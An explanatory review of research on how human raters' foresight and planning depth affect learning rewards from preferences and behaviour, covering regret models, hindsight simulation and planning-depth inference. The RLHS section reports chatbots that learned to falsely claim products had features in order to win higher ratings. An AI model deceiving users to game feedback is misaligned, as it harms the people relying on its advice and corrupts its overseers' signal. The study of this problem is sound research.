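Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They lost one point per step on ordinary road and two on brick road, gained one for a coin, and lost one for a roadblock. Mechanical Turk workers learned these values, played the game, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

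The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing badly on a test of the rules, and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 had made 1,812 comparisons. Since the researchers knew the true rewards, they could calculate how well each model predicted these choices. They measured this by *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to people's answers. The last column below converts loss back into a rough probability.

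| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Probability given to people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weights fitted to the data | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret did better than partial return, but no model predicted people well. This is partly because people could answer "same", and none of these models can do better than a 50/50 guess on those answers. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so regret's advantage might be smaller for ordinary comparisons.

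The last row comes from a model that fits the weight of each part of the regret formula to the data. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the regret model has weights of −1 on the starting value and 1 on the final value, and the partial return model has 0 on both. The best-fitting weights were −0.53 and 0.94. People gave almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half the regret model's weight to where it began. Ignoring the start entirely would mean giving a van credit for having started near its destination.

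These 50 people may look further ahead than most. Two of the seven test questions asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick could ever be a good choice. The correct answer is yes, because taking a penalty sometimes shortens the trip, but a person who considers only the next step is likely to say no.

The choice of model also affected what a program could learn from the comparisons. Programs that assumed regret learned to drive near-optimally more often than those that assumed partial return when given batches of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, but both kinds always did so with about 180 or more. Programs that assumed partial return reached this level only after the researchers collected extra pairs designed to suit that model. Before then, they drove worse than a van moving at random.

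Under the partial return model, comparing clips of equal length can't show whether a step is good or bad in itself. If every step earned a point instead of losing one, both three-step clips would score six points higher and the model would predict the same choices. But the van could then keep earning points by never arriving, so the best route would change, and the regret model's predictions would change with it. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret are enough to recover the right set of best policies, and that comparisons made by partial return sometimes aren't.

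### When the learner assumes too little foresight

Systems that assume partial return have often worked well anyway. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return ends up estimating the *advantage* of each action:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

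The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. In the van example, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, although each step loses one point. If the destination lies to the east, the learner infers that driving east loses no points and driving west loses two.

Treating advantages as rewards does no harm on the same map. Knox and colleagues proved that a learner with the exact advantages would still find the best policies. It would also find them faster, because the learned numbers already include the planning. On a new map with the destination to the west, however, the van would keep driving east, because the learner has treated a judgement about one journey as a general preference for east. The true reward of minus one per step would still lead the van west.

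Estimation errors can cause trouble even on the original map. Suppose every estimate is 1.5 points too high, an error that doesn't show up in equal-length comparisons. A step towards the destination then seems to earn 1.5 points, and a step away seems to lose only 0.5. The van seems to gain a point each time it steps forward and back, so it keeps doing that and never delivers anything.

Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on small grids, with computer-generated preferences. Using the estimates as rewards, instead of taking the action with the highest estimate, changed the result in 75 simulations. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the best available loop gained or lost points and whether the task should end. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with every further step worth zero, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

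Systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 learned from comparisons of single replies, and the training treated each reply as though no conversation followed. Knox and colleagues argue that this is an arbitrary choice if raters judge by partial return, and a strange one for a system that holds long conversations. It makes sense if raters judge by regret, because they have already allowed for the rest of the conversation and the system only has to give the reply with the highest score. The code is the same under both interpretations, and Knox and colleagues didn't measure whether people who rate chatbots think about later messages.

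### Changing how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's preferences fit a given model. Using a similar delivery game, they compared ordinary raters with raters they had steered towards judging behaviour by partial return or regret.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes (*p* < .01) | Yes (*p* < .01) |
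| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (*p* < .01) | Yes (*p* < .01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested in another | 10 | Yes (*p* < .01) | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly (*p* < .05) | Not significant |

Showing people the numbers is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Teaching is practical but tiring. People who learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained raters already judged largely by regret.

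When people's preferences matched the model more closely, the program usually learned a better reward function. The clearest exception was teaching people partial return and testing them in the same game, which gave worse results than no teaching. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of partial return described above. Even people who follow the model faithfully can leave out information the learner needs.

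Ordinary raters saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but this wording moved their judgements significantly towards regret.

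The statistical tests compare individual judgements, not people, and each person made as many as 50 judgements. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two unusual raters could account for a small effect.

When a question is about immediate outcomes, an answer that ignores later ones doesn't show that the person is short-sighted. A learner that receives only the choices can't tell whether the person was following the question or lacked foresight, so the question's wording should be kept with the data.

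### What people expect the agent to do next

The regret model assumes that raters expect flawless behaviour after the clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people instead imagine the agent they think they are training. Their model replaces *A\** with the advantage under the policy the rater expects, π<sub>belief</sub>. Leaving out discounting, it is

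$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\beta \sum_{\sigma_1} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)}}{e^{\beta \sum_{\sigma_1} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)} + e^{\beta \sum_{\sigma_2} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)}}$$

Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is worth 10 points if the car stays on it and −50 if it falls, and the inland road is worth 6. A rater who expects perfect driving should prefer the cliff road. A rater who thinks the chance of a fall is more than about 7% should prefer the inland road, even though both raters have the same values and look equally far ahead.

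Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, fast in one clip and cautiously in the other. Of the 259 participants, the researchers kept 46 in each group after excluding those who failed attention checks and equalizing the group sizes.

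People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (*p* = .015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with the highest confidence. The crash video also lowered people's opinion of the car, as measured by GPT-4's scores of their written comments. This supports the explanation that the video changed people's beliefs about the car, but the crash may also have reminded them that roads are dangerous.

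In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, a rater who assumed it never did produced a policy that scored −8.45, compared with −7.36 for a rater with the correct belief. When the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, the rater with the correct belief produced the lower-scoring policy, at 1.47 compared with 3.11.

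Foresight is harder to infer from choices because raters who look different distances ahead can make the same choice. A rater who prefers a clip of a fast car may be considering only what the clip shows, or may be thinking well beyond it and trusting the driver.

### Ratings given before the consequences

People who rate a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation often haven't acted on it yet, so they see less of the outcome than people who rate a driving clip. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see what each product offers, so the customer asks it questions and then buys one of three products or nothing.

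Liang and colleagues scored the outcome as *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.67.

One experiment trained small Llama models as chatbots, using feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer. When the feedback came at the end of the conversation, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while its true utility fell. The chatbots learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

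Their remedy, *hindsight simulation*, delays the rating. After the simulated customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. Only then does the customer rate the chatbot. These are the results for one of the models, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
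|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

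| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they knew the outcome, so a trainer could hardly have used their first ratings to tell which was better. This is good evidence that early ratings can be badly wrong. The size of the gap is probably weaker evidence about real shopping, because real customers also care about things that nobody listed, whereas the researchers assigned each participant a requirement, showed replies that the chatbots had generated in advance, and revealed exactly the fact that true utility depends on.

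The high early ratings aren't evidence that people fail to look ahead. A customer who believes a false claim that a television is 8K may imagine years of use and rate it highly. Looking further ahead wouldn't correct the rating, because the customer would still be imagining an 8K television.

The paper's mathematical result covers a different problem. It considers a rater who sees *N* steps of consequences and ignores everything later. The rater's estimate of the difference between two options is then off by at most

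$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1 - \gamma}$$

where γ is the discount per step and the rewards lie between r̲ and r̄. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with ten steps and about 0.05 with fifty. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case with no hindsight. That describes a rater who never thinks about the future, whereas the customers in the experiments did think about it and the chatbot misled them.

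### Errors in the simulator

One objection to hindsight simulation is that it replaces people's mistakes about the future with a language model's. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product. Its predictions may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them worse by lying, so training no longer rewards lies. The last row of the training results supports this reply. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, yet true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

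The reply addresses deception but not bias. If a simulator wrongly predicts that every cheap laptop will break within a year, the chatbot gets better ratings by steering people towards expensive ones. It can do this without lying, and its customers still lose money. Shopping is also an easy test because the main consequence is whether a product has a certain feature, which the researchers' product table shows. Predicting how a career change or a medical treatment turns out would require much more knowledge. Liang and colleagues expect complicated, multi-stage situations to need more adaptive simulation.

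### Asking again later

Using real consequences would remove the need for a simulator. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should collect ratings when people use a chatbot and again after they have acted on its answers. They base this on earlier psychology research, which suggests that people form preferences partly in response to the situation and revise them as they learn more. The paper also presents BITE, a browser extension that collects both ratings. It prompts the user for the second when an email arrives that resembles an earlier conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel.

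The new evidence is slight. Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down, and trust was the only one of the five qualities to change significantly (*p* = .045). With five independent tests and no real change, the chance of at least one result below .05 would still be about 23%. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but this result was not significant, presumably because the changes came from very few people.

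A matching email also doesn't show that anyone acted on the advice, and asking people to reconsider a rating may itself prompt a change. The interviews give a better idea of what a second rating could add. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Thinking further ahead during the chat would not have revealed this. Another came to think more highly of an answer after reading several papers on the subject.

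Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is correct, and it may not deserve more weight than the earlier one. A later rating can still be mistaken, since someone may stay pleased with a poor investment because they never compared it with a better one. A system could aim at people's well-being instead of their ratings, but its designers would then have to decide what counts as well-being and over how many years to measure it. The shopping experiments avoided this difficulty by using a formula to define what was good for the customer.

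### Foresight as an unknown quantity

None of these studies estimates how far ahead a rater looks. Knox and colleagues allow for an unknown discount factor in their 2022 proofs, but they generally fix it at 1 when learning from data and describe a rater's own discount factor as unobservable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose a model and steer people towards it. Dandekar and colleagues let raters' beliefs vary in the simulation but set those beliefs themselves. Liang and colleagues decide how much of the outcome to reveal.

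The fitted weight of 0.94 on the final value comes closest to measuring how far ahead people looked. It shows that people cared about where the van ended up, but it doesn't give a number of steps, because the final value is calculated assuming perfect driving all the way to the destination.

A direct estimate would be easy to set up. Let *V<sub>k</sub>*(*s*) be the most reward that the agent could collect in the next *k* steps from state *s*. For two clips with the same starting point, the rater could score each one as

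$$\Sigma_\sigma r + V_k(s_n)$$

With *k* = 0 this is the partial return model. When actions have predictable results and *k* is large enough to reach the end of the task, it predicts the same choices as the regret model. Suppose arriving is worth 50 points, every other step costs 1, and two clips with equal partial returns end four and eight steps from the destination:

| Steps the rater looks ahead | Value of ending four steps away | Value of ending eight steps away | Chance of choosing the nearer clip |
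|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| 5 | 47 | −5 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 47 | 43 | 98% |

A rater who is indifferent between these clips probably looks fewer than four steps ahead. Pairs of clips that end at other distances would narrow the estimate. The rewards are known here, which helps rule out the possibility that a rater ignores a distant destination because they don't want to go there. Knox and colleagues taught their participants the rewards and published the 1,812 comparisons, so anyone could try fitting *k* to them.

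## Estimating planning depth from what people do

Someone playing a game or crossing a road makes a long series of choices, and their mistakes can show how far ahead they were looking. Psychologists have used such choices to measure planning depth, usually in games where the experimenters set the rewards. Machine-learning researchers have tried to infer the depth and the rewards together, which is harder.

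### How far people look ahead

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and every move gained or lost a fixed amount that the volunteers had learned. They had to plan two to eight moves, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

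For the group with the smallest of these losses, one three-move route lost 70, lost another 20 and then gained 140, for a total of +50. The best route that avoided the large loss ended at −20. In the model that Huys and colleagues fitted, a person works through a route move by move and may stop at any point, ignoring whatever comes after. The route's apparent value is then

$$V = r_1 + (1 - q_1)\left[\, r_2 + (1 - q_2)\, r_3 \,\right]$$

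where *r* is the gain or loss on each move and *q* is the chance of stopping after it. Suppose the chance is 0.2 after every move. The route then seems to be worth about 4 instead of 50, which is still better than the alternative. If the chance rises to 0.5 after a large loss, the route seems to be worth −24, and the person avoids it.

People tended to stop looking ahead when they reached a large loss, which Huys and colleagues call pruning. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. A model that assumed everyone looked all the way to the end matched 77% of choices, while the best model, which included pruning and an attraction to boxes that had paid off in the past, matched 91%.

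Pruning cost nothing in the group with losses of 140, because an equally good route always avoided them. It cost the other two groups money, but they pruned about as much. Depth also varied with the size of the problem. People would accept a large loss for a larger gain when they had three moves to plan, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a sequence of five.

These results matter for inferring values because pruning looks like a strong dislike of losses. Suppose a route loses 100 and then gains 140. Someone who stops at the loss values the route at −100, as does someone who considers the whole route but feels the loss as if it were 240. Huys and colleagues could test the two explanations against each other because they set the amounts and varied what came after each loss. People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the data still favoured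 pruning after the model allowed for this.

A person who stops planning after a few steps may still have some idea of what comes next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Keramati and colleagues (2016) in which people made choices in three stages. A mixture of strategies that added up the same rewards to different depths fitted those choices better than any single strategy. People also planned less deeply under time pressure. In the model from that experiment, people work out the first few steps and then rely on values learned from past outcomes, much as a chess player calculates three moves ahead and then judges the resulting position.

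Chess is too complicated for precise estimates of planning depth, while most laboratory tasks are too small for anyone to plan very far ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a board game of intermediate difficulty. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) describe it as a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers fitted a search program to people's moves and used the fitted program to estimate how deeply they planned. According to Oxford Talks' *Human planning in large state spaces*, the program also predicts where players look and how long they take, which makes it more plausible that it captures something about their thinking. The main result, according to the commentary *Searching for answers* (2023), is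 that players searched more deeply as their skill improved.

Planning depth therefore depends on the person, the time available, the size of the problem and what the person sees along the way. Players of the gem puzzles also adjusted their depth to the puzzle. A learner that assumes one fixed depth for everyone will be wrong about many people much of the time.

### A hidden budget for thinking

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* shows how a limit on planning can mislead a learner. An agent in a maze goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to find. When the walls make the orange star harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star hasn't become any longer. The usual softmax rule can't explain the switch, because it makes mistakes depend on how much the options are worth, and only the difficulty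 of finding the route has changed. A helper who understood the limit could tell the agent to turn right at the start.

The proposed model gives each agent a budget *b*, the number of steps for which it runs a planning algorithm before acting. The learner doesn't see the budget, so it sums over the possibilities:

$$P(a \mid s, i) = \sum_b P(b \mid i)\, \pi(a \mid s, R, b)$$

Here *P*(*b* | *i*) is how often agent *i* uses budget *b*, *R* is the reward function, and π is the probability of action *a* for an agent that stops planning after *b* steps. The latent-horizon listener does the same with the speaker horizon. The learner looks for the rewards and budgets that together best explain the observed actions.

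A learner can try every budget in a single run if the planning algorithm can stop at any step and return the best answer so far. Many planning algorithms can do this, and computer scientists call them *anytime algorithms*. To find out what an agent would do after 20 steps, the learner has to go through steps 1 to 19 anyway, and it can record the answer at each one. This takes 20 steps in total, while a separate search for every budget from 1 to 20 would take 210.

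The researchers first tried this on synthetic agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a softmax model that treated mistakes as noise. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the softmax model showed no meaningful difference between the agents.

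The noise model was easy to beat, since guessing among four directions would be right about a quarter of the time. The agents also planned with the same algorithm that the learner assumed, which can't be taken for granted with people. Even so, the learner got more than half of the moves wrong. Some of those errors were unavoidable because the agents acted partly at random, but the researchers attribute the errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. If they are right, the learner misjudged the agents' rewards even though it had their planning depths right.

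The other two tests used human data. In 948 games, a speaker described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch was a more obvious purple. The budget here counted rounds of reasoning about the listener, as in the Rational Speech Act framework, not steps into the future. The inferred budgets were plausible, since the weakest pairs seemed to speak literally and the stronger ones sometimes reasoned about their partner. But they hardly helped the model identify the colour that the speaker meant. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the noise model. When they grouped games by difficulty, it did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

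In chess, the budget was the number of positions that a search program examined before moving. The estimated budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier method and 42.1% for a program that imitated players without searching. The budget isn't quite a measure of depth, since a player can examine the same number of positions along many short lines or a few long ones. The researchers also assumed that every player wanted to win, and they estimated how good each position was before fitting the budgets. The result is therefore evidence that one can estimate how much people think, but it doesn't test whether doing so helps a learner infer what they want.

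### A depth that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues tried to infer both from people playing fast-moving games. They built on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which two programs train against each other. One program controls, say, a simulated pedestrian. The other looks at single moves and estimates the probability that a real person made them:

$$D(s, a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

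π(*a* | *s*) is how often the simulated pedestrian makes that move in that situation, and *f* is a score that the second program adjusts to tell the two apart. The first program uses *f* as its reward. If the simulated pedestrian waits at the kerb less often than the person does, the score for waiting goes up, and the simulated pedestrian learns to wait more. After many rounds, *f* gives an estimate of the person's reward function.

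Standard AIRL assumes that people consider every future step. The new method, SC-AIRL, replaces its single planner with four that share one reward function but have different depths. Leaving out some details of the training, a planner with depth *h* values a course of action at

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^h\, V^h(s_h)$$

The sum covers the next *h* steps, with γ set to 0.99 so that each step counts almost as much as the one before. *V<sup>h</sup>* is the planner's learned estimate of everything after that, much like the values that Keramati's participants fell back on. A *router* then decides how much weight each planner gets in the current situation:

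$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

For example, when close to a vehicle, the two-step planner waited about 35% of the time and the ten-step planner about 23%. If the estimate used only these two planners and only the waiting rate, a person who waited 32% of the time there would get a weight of three quarters on the two-step planner. The router infers depth only from how often people take each action, so a person who waits more for some other reason can also look like a shallow planner.

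Kim and colleagues used recordings from two games and fitted a separate model to each player. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to get a pedestrian across a series of roads, and the planners looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the second, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the planners looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. The researchers set aside some of the maps and traffic scenarios and measured how often each method's most likely action matched what the person did there:

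| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner with a fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four planners, weights fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing game, about three fifths of the improvement over standard AIRL came from switching to a single planner with limited depth. Letting the depth change from moment to moment contributed more on the highway, but part of the gain there came just from combining several planners. In one training run, weighting all four planners equally everywhere scored 68.8%, and adding the router raised the score to 72.0%.

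In the highway scenarios set aside for testing, drivers left the controls alone about 79% of the time, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched direct imitation and beaten SC-AIRL on accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure when one action is so common. Kim and colleagues also compared how the simulated players behaved when left to play on their own. In both games, SC-AIRL came closer than standard AIRL to people's mix of actions. In the crossing game, players simulated with standard AIRL waited less often than people did, by 15.5 percentage points, and SC-AIRL cut that gap to 4.9. This is better evidence than the accuracy scores that limited depth helps to reproduce behaviour.

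### Anxiety and impulsivity

If the inferred depth reflects something real about a person, it should be related to other facts about them. Kim and colleagues compared it with questionnaires the players filled in. In the crossing game, more anxious people varied their depth less between situations (a correlation of −0.30, *p* = .033). The link was weaker after the researchers controlled for how well people played (−0.23, *p* = .108).

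Even the first figure may have little to do with adapting to the situation. The researchers simulated players whose depth didn't depend on the situation, gave each one the same overall mix of depths as a real participant, and reran the analysis. The correlation with anxiety was −0.24. The correlation also depended on how long they trained the router. They chose the length partly because it ranked people consistently across training runs. A router trained for less time predicted behaviour in the crossing game better, and its correlation with anxiety was close to zero (−0.08).

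Kim and colleagues compared people's impulsivity with how much their planning depth changed near a vehicle. People generally seemed to plan less deeply near a vehicle when crossing and more deeply near one when driving. In both games, impulsive people tended to shift further in the usual direction. After allowing for scores, the correlation between impulsivity and the change in depth was 0.42 on the highway (*p* = .003) and −0.25 in the crossing game (*p* = .080). But when the researchers retrained the highway model on the same data, the ranking of people by this shift changed considerably, with an average correlation of about 0.2 between runs. They averaged three runs to reduce the problem. The measure is not yet reliable enough to assess individuals, and Kim and colleagues don't offer it for diagnosis.

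### When the inferred rewards agree

Comparing the reward functions matters most for inferring what people value. Kim and colleagues used the rewards from each method to score every action in the situations each person had met, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. They also trained each method more than once to see how closely its results agreed across runs.

| Rewards compared | Pedestrian crossing | Highway driving |
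|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL and standard AIRL | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Two runs of SC-AIRL | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of standard AIRL | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In the highway game, the two methods agreed about as well as two runs of the same method. In the crossing game, they agreed slightly less well. Modelling limited planning depth improved the predictions considerably in both games but changed the inferred values only a little.

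This result suggests that a learner can assume unlimited foresight and still get the values roughly right. It gives no support to the claim that a learner needs the right depth to infer the right values. But this experiment was unlikely to reveal a large effect of assuming the wrong depth, even if there is one.

SC-AIRL learns the reward function first, with all four planners weighted equally, and trains the router only afterwards, so the inferred changes in depth can't affect the inferred rewards. The planners also aren't really short-sighted, because each estimates what lies beyond its last step. Kim and colleagues show that if those estimates were perfect, depth would on average make no difference to how a planner evaluates an action. Consequences in both games arrive within a minute at most, whereas the mistake made by the buyer of cheap shoes takes months to show.

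Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, because the comparison measures the two sets of rewards against each other, not against the score that players were trying to earn. A correlation of 0.75 does not guarantee the same decisions either. Both reward functions favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten types of crossing situation that the researchers examined. They differed most when the pedestrian was off the road and a car was very close, a case that a robot helping people across the road would need to get right. The standard method favoured moving forward much more strongly in that case.

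Kim and colleagues treat the reward function as a description of one person in one environment, and don't use it in environments that work differently. A mistake about planning depth would probably matter most in those other environments. The delivery van that had learned to value driving east did well until its destination moved, and its behaviour on the first map would not have revealed the problem.

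### Discounts and fixed horizons

Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with two earlier ones. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, infer a separate discount for each person and one reward function for everyone. They worked with problems small enough to list every situation in a table. Sharing the rewards lets the learner combine evidence from patient and impatient people, but the learner must then explain every difference between people as a difference in patience. If one commuter takes the coast road because it is prettier and another takes the motorway, a shared reward function cannot represent their different tastes.

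Discounting and limited planning depth also predict different behaviour. Suppose someone can have one point now or a larger prize in ten steps. With a discount of 0.8 per step, each point of the prize is worth about 0.11 points now, so the person waits for any prize above roughly 9.3 points. A person who looks only three steps ahead, and has no idea what lies beyond, takes the single point however large the prize is. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, no constant discount per step can reproduce a sharp cut-off. A researcher could therefore tell these two people apart by raising the prize, but the test wouldn't show whether the second person lacks foresight or doesn't care about later steps.

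Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used one fixed horizon to predict people's routes. The horizon is *receding*, meaning that the planner looks a set number of steps ahead, moves one step and looks again. According to Kim and colleagues, a horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. That makes a short horizon attractive for planning across a huge road network, but it doesn't show that drivers think ten steps ahead, because a ten-step planner and an unlimited one will often choose the same next turn.

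### Predicting actions and recovering values

Better predictions are weak evidence that a learner has found the right values, though they are often the main evidence for a model of planning. In both of Kim and colleagues' games, the most accurate method in the table was direct imitation, which has no reward function. Milli and Dragan prove that predictions can become more accurate while the inferred values become less accurate.

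A direct test needs people whose values the researchers know and whose planning depth they can change. Kim and colleagues suggest using time pressure to change how far a person looks ahead, to check the inferred depth. The same experiment could also check the inferred values. If players earn points under published rules, first with plenty of time and then in a hurry, a learner that handles depth correctly should infer the same reward function from both sessions. A learner that assumes unlimited foresight might conclude that the players' values had changed under time pressure.

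Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, came closer to such a test, though with language models in place of people. They instructed the models to care to different degrees about their own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment, and had them play three games of up to five rounds. The learner then inferred these weights together with a discount and the chance ω that the player looked only one round ahead. Leaving out a small allowance for random choices, the probability of an action was

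$$P(a \mid s) = \omega\, P_{\text{short}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \omega)\, P_{\text{long}}(a \mid s)$$

where the first term describes a player who considers only the current round and the second a player who considers all the remaining ones.

The inferred weights correlated strongly with the instructions, at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Inferring the weights and the planning together also predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. But for models told to care only about the environment, the average inferred environmental weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. In the second game, the learner may have misjudged the models or the models may not have followed the instruction, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and planning together isn't guaranteed to separate them uniquely.

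They also compared choices in the final round, when neither the discount nor the depth can affect the decision because no later rounds remain. A learner could use the same idea with people by giving extra weight to choices that have no later consequences. Even these choices can mislead, though. In Huys and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with one move left from one of the six boxes could gain 20 or lose 20. They took the loss about 40% of the time, apparently because that move had so often led to the big gain on earlier trials. A learner that assumed these last moves reflected people's preferences would have concluded that people don't much mind losing 20.

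## What a wrong horizon does to the inferred values

Suppose a shop sells two pairs of shoes that both keep feet dry for six months. The cheap pair then leaks, while the durable pair costs $30 more and lasts another 18 months. One buyer values dry feet at $5 a month, so the durable pair would give them $90 of extra benefit for an extra $30. But the buyer thinks only about the first six months, when both pairs work equally well, so they buy the cheap one.

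A learner wants to know whether dry feet are worth $5 or $1 a month to this buyer, and starts out thinking both equally likely. It assumes that the buyer compared the full two years and chose by softmax, with β at 0.1 per dollar:

| Value of a dry month | Net advantage of the durable pair | Chance of buying the cheap pair |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $60 | 0.2% |
| $1 | −$12 | 77% |

The probability the learner assigns to $5 falls from 50% to 0.3%. It models the buyer as having considered the later benefit and rejected it, so it infers that the buyer doesn't want it. A learner given the buyer's actual six-month horizon would have stayed at 50%, because over six months the cheap pair is $30 better regardless of how much the buyer values dry feet.

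The mistake does harm once the learner chooses for the buyer. If a cobbler offers 12 more dry months for $30, the repair is worth $60 to the buyer, but the learner values it at about $12 and refuses. A learner that had never seen the purchase would have valued it at $36 and accepted. The loss grows with the benefit of the repair, so if the cobbler offers five more years for $100, the mistaken learner's refusal costs the buyer $200.

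Suppose the buyer looks two years ahead and pays $30 extra for the durable pair, but the learner assumes they looked only six months ahead. Over six months the durable pair keeps their feet no drier than the cheaper pair, so the learner has to attribute the extra spending to something else. Say the durable pair is leather, and the learner initially assigns equal probability to leather being worth $40 to the buyer and being worth nothing. After the purchase, the probability it assigns to $40 rises to 94%, and it may later pay $35 extra for leather slippers even though the buyer doesn't care about leather. With the right horizon, that probability would have risen to only 61%, and the learner would also have become more confident that the buyer values dry feet.

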